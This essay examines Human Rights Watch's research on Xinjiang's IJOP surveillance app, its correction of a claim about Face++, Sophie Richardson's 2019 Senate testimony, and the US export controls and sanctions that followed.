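In April 2026 the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs published *China's Technogenocide*, a student paper by Cota, Elkins and colleagues that describes a far more automated system. They write that the authorities can flag people for routine behaviour "often without any human decision-maker involved", and that the "AI-powered" IJOP automatically assesses risk and prompts detention, interrogation or "re-education".

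The sentence about human decision-makers is in the executive summary and has no source. The paper's case study of the IJOP has notes, but they all lead to Human Rights Watch's publications of 2018 and 2019, which describe officials who visit people, fill in forms and decide whether the police should investigate further. Even Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang, China* (2019), a short illustrated summary for general readers, refers to lists of people "to be evaluated by officials for detention".

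An alert normally goes through an official before it leads to a detention, and the paper by Cota and colleagues offers no evidence that it doesn't. They do have a point if their claim is read narrowly, because the central system can probably send an alert about a mismatched car without anyone approving it first, and the instruction to arrest someone at a checkpoint may leave the officer little choice.

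Officials make this judgment under pressure, though. The app scores them for completing tasks, lets supervisors follow their progress and logs their location when they submit information. This pressure is a different problem from automation, and it puts more of the responsibility on the people who run the system.

### The Face++ correction

In a significant error, the first edition of the May 2019 report stated that the app used facial recognition by Face++, a brand of the Beijing company Megvii, to compare people with the photos on their identity cards. Human Rights Watch wrote in a note that companies have to buy a licence to use Face++ in an app, which implied a business relationship. It also recommended that Face++, CETC, the app's developer, Baidu and Hikvision make sure they were not supporting the Strike Hard Campaign.

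Megvii told Human Rights Watch on 1 May, the day before publication, that it had no relationship with the IJOP. Bloomberg reported that the company also said it had granted no licences related to the app. On 27 May Megvii wrote again to say that its access logs showed the Face++ account in the code had never been in active use. Human Rights Watch re-examined the app and found that the Face++ code was in the login function and did not work. Human Rights Watch (2019) explained in a note to the corrected edition that the code was not connected to the screens police would use, and that developers often leave dead code in an app.

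Human Rights Watch published the correction in early June, and the South China Morning Post reported that the organisation had backtracked. It removed Face++ from its recommendations but said they still applied to any company supplying public security technology in Xinjiang. It withdrew the claim that Face++ enabled the app to compare faces with identity photos, but not the finding that the app can do this. The mistake could have harmed Megvii, which was reportedly one of five Chinese companies that the US government was considering cutting off from American technology, according to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*.

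The investigators had already met a similar problem with code for searching book contents. Human Rights Watch had suspected from this code that the app scanned books for banned titles, but Cure53 found that nothing in the app used it. Checking before publication whether the app used the Face++ code would probably have prevented the error. The findings about missions are less vulnerable to this kind of mistake because they draw on alerts, menus and reply forms that fit together, rather than on one isolated piece of code. The web version of the report has the correction, but the original claim about Face++ is still in an early PDF and in the BuzzFeed News story.

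## How Richardson presented the findings and what she asked governments to do

On 5 June 2019, around the time Human Rights Watch corrected its claim about Face++, Richardson testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The hearing marked thirty years since the army crushed the Tiananmen protests and covered China as a whole. The other two witnesses were Xiao Qiang, founder of the news site China Digital Times, and Christopher Walker of the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds to support democratic groups abroad.

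Richardson submitted a written statement and read out a shorter one. Only the written statement contrasts Chinese with American policing, and only the spoken one mentions end-user bans, which block sales of any product to a particular buyer. Each summarizes the 68-page report on the IJOP app in three sentences, which total about 130 words in the written version. Neither mentions Face++ or its owner, Megvii.

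### Surveillance across China

Richardson's main claim was that the Chinese authorities are developing surveillance technology that "aspires to engineer a dissent-free society". She argued that people in China cannot stop this because the courts are politicised, the press is not free and citizens have no political rights. Many don't understand what is happening until it affects them or their families. The IJOP was the last of her four examples.

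Richardson began with the Police Cloud, a Ministry of Public Security data project that "appears to be national". She said it collects medical histories, supermarket memberships and delivery records, and links much of this to identity card numbers. Police use it to work out where people have been and with whom, for example by checking who stayed in a hotel together. They also use it to predict what people will do. They can then label anyone a threat, and that person has no way to find out or object.

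Richardson was more careful about social credit than the committee's chairman, James Risch, who had opened the hearing by talking about people unable to buy a plane ticket because of a low "social credit score". She described a set of blacklists that can keep people off high-speed trains or stop them getting a mortgage, and said it was an open question how the lists would eventually connect to police surveillance. Her written example was Li Xiaolin, a human rights lawyer whom the authorities blacklisted for not apologising "sincerely" enough in a defamation case. Nobody told him he had been blacklisted, so he could not contest it.

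Her third example was the compulsory collection of DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from Xinjiang residents aged 12 to 65, partly through what the authorities presented as a free health programme. Human Rights Watch had found that Thermo Fisher Scientific, a Massachusetts company, sold DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police during this period. The company agreed to stop selling them in the region after questions from Human Rights Watch, members of Congress and the New York Times.

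In the boldest sentence of her written statement, Richardson said the purpose of all this data was apparently to predict everyday life and resistance and "ultimately, to engineer and control reality". Human Rights Watch had used almost the same words in its May 2019 report, but about something narrower. It was interpreting the research topics put forward for grants at a laboratory that CETC had set up in Urumqi in 2017 with the Xinjiang police and researchers from the national police ministry. A list of topics is decent evidence of what the police would like to be able to do, but little evidence of what the IJOP or the Police Cloud could do in 2019. Richardson kept the word "apparently", but senators had no way of knowing how little evidence she had for the claim.

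She was also a little imprecise about the number of detainees. The May report gave it as "up to one million," but she wrote "one million" in her statement. Her figure was still cautious for the hearing, where senators cited figures ranging from nearly one million to three million.

Finally, she told senators that these abuses "no longer stay inside China". ZTE, a telecoms company, had sold surveillance equipment to Ethiopia's government, which used it to monitor opponents. The voice recognition company iFlytek was helping the police ministry build a national voice database and working with American universities. Hikvision, the camera maker owned by CETC, sold its products around the world, including in the United States. In answer to Senator Edward Markey, she added that Mandalay, Myanmar, was reportedly considering a Chinese "smart cities" network. These examples show that Chinese companies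 sell surveillance equipment abroad, some of it to abusive governments, but none involves the export of the IJOP itself.

### The comparison with American policing

After describing the Police Cloud in her written statement, Richardson wrote that "this is not the same as predictive policing in the US". Her reason was that in China nobody can see how the police decide that someone is a threat, and nobody can challenge the decision. Her contrast is therefore about legal remedies, and would hold even if both countries used identical software.

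China's surveillance techniques overlap with those used in democracies. Human Rights Watch traced part of China's approach back to "intelligence-led policing", a model that British police pioneered in the 1990s and the Chinese police ministry began to adopt in 2003. In a footnote, it acknowledged that surveillance can also erode democratic institutions, but argued that privacy laws, independent courts, free media and civil society groups help expose and check it.

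The claim that people in Xinjiang have no remedy is well supported. After the authorities released Ehmet from a political education camp in 2017, his identity card set off a sound at checkpoints. Police told him he was on a blacklist. His village police refused his request to travel, though he was eventually allowed to leave the region. Nur, another former detainee, said his relatives' cards had been setting off checkpoint machines since the authorities took him away.

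Richardson was right that the two systems differ, but her claim about the United States is weaker because she offered no evidence for it. American police do not always meet the standard she implied. The same footnote cites Human Rights Watch's own research on the secret origins of evidence in American criminal cases, and a defendant who doesn't know where the evidence came from will struggle to contest it. In a written answer to Senator Robert Menendez after the hearing, Xiao said that American surveillance technologies were "widely used in dubious ways at home", which made US criticism of China less credible.

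### Checking the IJOP passage

Richardson told senators that the authorities treat "many ordinary and legal" behaviours as suspicious, and gave four examples. She said that the app flags people for interrogation if they behave in these ways, and that some of them end up in camps. The table compares each claim with the evidence from the app, witnesses and official documents.

| Richardson's claim | What the evidence shows |
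|---|---|
| Not socialising with neighbours is suspicious, and so is often avoiding the front door | Shortened. These are two parts of one person type, which also requires that the person "acts suspiciously". An official selects it from a menu. |
| Using WhatsApp is suspicious | Supported. Officials record it as one of 51 network tools, and it is also on a form for missions about phones. |
| Being related to someone with a new phone number is suspicious | Supported. This can trigger an investigative mission. |
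| "The app then flags such people for interrogation" | Partly supported. The central system issues the flags and the app delivers them. Nothing in the code connects the front-door item to a flag. |
| Some of these people are then sent to camps | Supported by witnesses and official reports, but not by the code. |

In the summary of its May report, Human Rights Watch dropped the words "acts suspiciously" from the front-door example. Richardson, who had edited that report, then presented the remaining two parts as separate examples, so a senator could reasonably have thought that using the back door was enough to get a person flagged.

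Richardson's least well supported claim about the IJOP is in her written statement, where she wrote that using the back door is suspicious and that the authorities "can know that and investigate and punish you for it". An official can record the habit, and a visiting cadre or a neighbour could notice it. But Human Rights Watch documented no case of anyone punished for it, and found no mission that begins with it.

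Richardson's two phone examples are much better. One of the forms for missions about phones has a menu of eight tools, including WhatsApp, and asks for the person's account name. Human Rights Watch noted that no Chinese law makes it a crime for individuals to use WhatsApp, so Richardson was right to call it legal. The app also suggests that officials ask the relatives of someone with a new number why that person got it. If she had used only these two examples, her next sentence about flags would have needed little correction.

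Richardson's four examples are all harmless, while the list of person types also includes people who know how to make explosives and people released after serving security-related sentences. Her selection is fair because she said "many" behaviours, not all, but her audience heard nothing about the entries a defender of the system would mention first.

Richardson had good reason to know that the link between being flagged and being sent to a camp was the hardest to document. On 11 February 2019 she and Arvind Ganesan, who ran Human Rights Watch's work on business, signed the letter to the chairmen of CETC and the app's developer. They asked how the IJOP identifies "problematic" people and how its analysis contributes to detention in the camps. They cited a government post on WeChat acknowledging that the system's data had helped to identify people to detain. Four months later, she told the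 Senate that "some" of the people flagged go to camps, which is about as much as the evidence could support. But she introduced the findings as "our research into the app", so a listener would naturally have assumed that the app's code also proved that flagged people were sent to camps.

She also left out the finding that much of the IJOP appears to run on simple if-then rules. She had already referred in her statement to datasets "unprecedented in human history", though she did not call the system artificial intelligence, and Xiao told the same hearing that AI would let the Chinese state target individuals in advance. After hearing this, most people would imagine something more sophisticated than a rule that checks whether a car's driver is its owner. Including the finding would not have hurt her case, because a crude rule that sends officials to question someone about a cousin's new phone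 number is at least as objectionable as a sophisticated one.

Richardson had to cover four surveillance programmes, Chinese companies abroad and a list of requests in a short statement to lawmakers. Nobody could expect her to explain person types as well, and she can be forgiven for shortening the front-door example. Human Rights Watch (2019) was blunter in the opening line of its news release, writing that the authorities were using the app to carry out "arbitrary detention".

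Instead of "the app then flags such people", Richardson could have written "Officials then question some of these people", which is just as short and closer to the truth, so lack of space doesn't explain her wording. The alternative would also have suited her purpose better because it names officials as the actors, and she was about to ask for sanctions on the individuals responsible.

### What she asked for

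Richardson's main requests, from the two statements and her answers to senators, were:

- export controls to keep technology used for abuses from the Chinese government and the companies that help it, including by adding companies to existing lists;
- sanctions under the Global Magnitsky Act, which allows the US government to freeze the assets of human rights abusers and ban them from travelling to the country;
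- swift adoption of the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act, which the committee had recently approved;
- checks by American companies and universities that their work does not contribute to abuses, known as due diligence;
- a ban on selling "just about anything" to any part of the Xinjiang government until someone independent could establish that the camps had closed;
- no assumptions about people from China, or limits on them, because of their nationality or ethnicity.

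Richardson argued for export controls by pointing to a gap in US law. After the Tiananmen killings, the United States banned the sale of crime control equipment to Chinese police, so in 2019 it was still illegal to sell them handcuffs but legal to sell them DNA sequencers. She told Menendez that Thermo Fisher had had all the right export licences. This was her strongest policy argument, because the gap had already let equipment through.

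An end-user ban depends on who is buying, so it does not require an up-to-date list of dangerous products. But Richardson's version was very broad. The Xinjiang government also runs hospitals and schools, and she did not discuss whether the ban should cover their supplies.

She was less sure how much American technology was already in use. When Senator Ted Cruz asked, she said she wished she had "a perfect answer", and that this was next on her organisation's list of research projects. She thought the difficulty of finding out was itself a problem. Most of the companies Human Rights Watch had spoken to had some policy on social responsibility, but few had a procedure for checking what they sold and to whom.

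Xiao was more specific in his written answers. He named Infinova, a New Jersey company, as a direct supplier of surveillance systems to the Xinjiang authorities, and listed Intel, Nvidia, Seagate and Western Digital as suppliers of components to Chinese surveillance firms. He also pointed out how hard it would be to draw up an accurate blacklist, using Megvii as his example.

The last request in the list was partly a warning to the committee. Senators were worried about spying at universities, and Cruz had introduced a bill on it that week. Richardson told Senator Mitt Romney that some people leave China because they want more freedom, and that the United States should not repeat its past mistake of targeting people for their citizenship or ethnicity. Her warning is compatible with asking universities to examine their partnerships with companies like iFlytek, as long as they investigate the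 institutions rather than the students.

Much of this follows the May report, in which Human Rights Watch named Xinjiang's Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, as someone governments should sanction. It also asked governments to add CETC to their export control lists. The United States had already listed CETC, but the request still made sense for other governments.

Richardson was frustrated that sanctions had not come sooner. When Markey mentioned a New York Times report that US officials were shelving the sanctions to protect trade talks with China, she replied that she did not know "how many more times" her side could ask. She also criticised the US withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council, which she said had made it much harder to build international pressure over Xinjiang.

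### What the US government did

In October 2019, four months after the hearing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which added 28 Chinese organisations to a list of bodies that American exporters generally can't supply without a government licence. The bureau uses the list for organisations it reasonably believes are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved.

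Twenty of the 28 were government bodies, including the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, which owns the IJOP, and the other eight were companies. The department said they were implicated in "China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* (2019). The law firm Baker McKenzie said this appeared to be the first time the department had used the list against companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under US export rules.

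Richardson had named two of the eight companies, Hikvision and iFlytek, to the Senate. Megvii was also listed, but this does not support the claim about the company that Human Rights Watch had withdrawn in June, because the department cited the wider campaign in Xinjiang, not the IJOP app.

The measure gave Richardson part of the end-user ban she wanted. An American company would now need a licence to sell a DNA sequencer to the Xinjiang police, even if the old rules on equipment such as handcuffs did not cover it. But the measure covered the police, not the whole regional government, and it required a licence rather than banning sales.

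The Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act became law in 2020. Then, on 9 July, thirteen months after the hearing, the U.S. Treasury Department used its Global Magnitsky powers to sanction Chen and three other current or former officials. *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials Pursuant to Global Magnitsky Human Rights* (2020) also names the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, its director, Wang Mingshan, and its former Party secretary, Huo Liujun. The fourth official was Zhu Hailun, a former deputy Party secretary of the region. On 31 July the department added two more officials and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, businesses and whole towns in the region.

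On paper, Richardson got a good part of what she had asked for within fourteen months, but nothing on record shows that her testimony changed the timing of the sanctions or the choice of targets. It was one part of a long campaign. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy organisation in Washington, recalled in *At last, accountability for human rights crimes against the Uyghur people* that more than 30 groups had joined it in calling for sanctions in September 2018, nine months before she spoke. Axios reported in *U.S. sanctions Chinese officials over Uighur human rights abuses* (2020) that American officials had long wanted them too.

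### Her later statements

In October 2021, three months after China had sanctioned her in turn, Richardson again discussed sanctions, along with Xinjiang and Hong Kong, on a podcast by NüVoices (2021). At Stanford in 2024 she researched how democracies support human rights in China, according to her author page at Just Security, an American site on law and policy. When Senator John Barrasso asked her much the same question in 2019, she suggested that governments hold formal human rights talks with independent Chinese activists and give them the kind of recognition normally reserved for another government.
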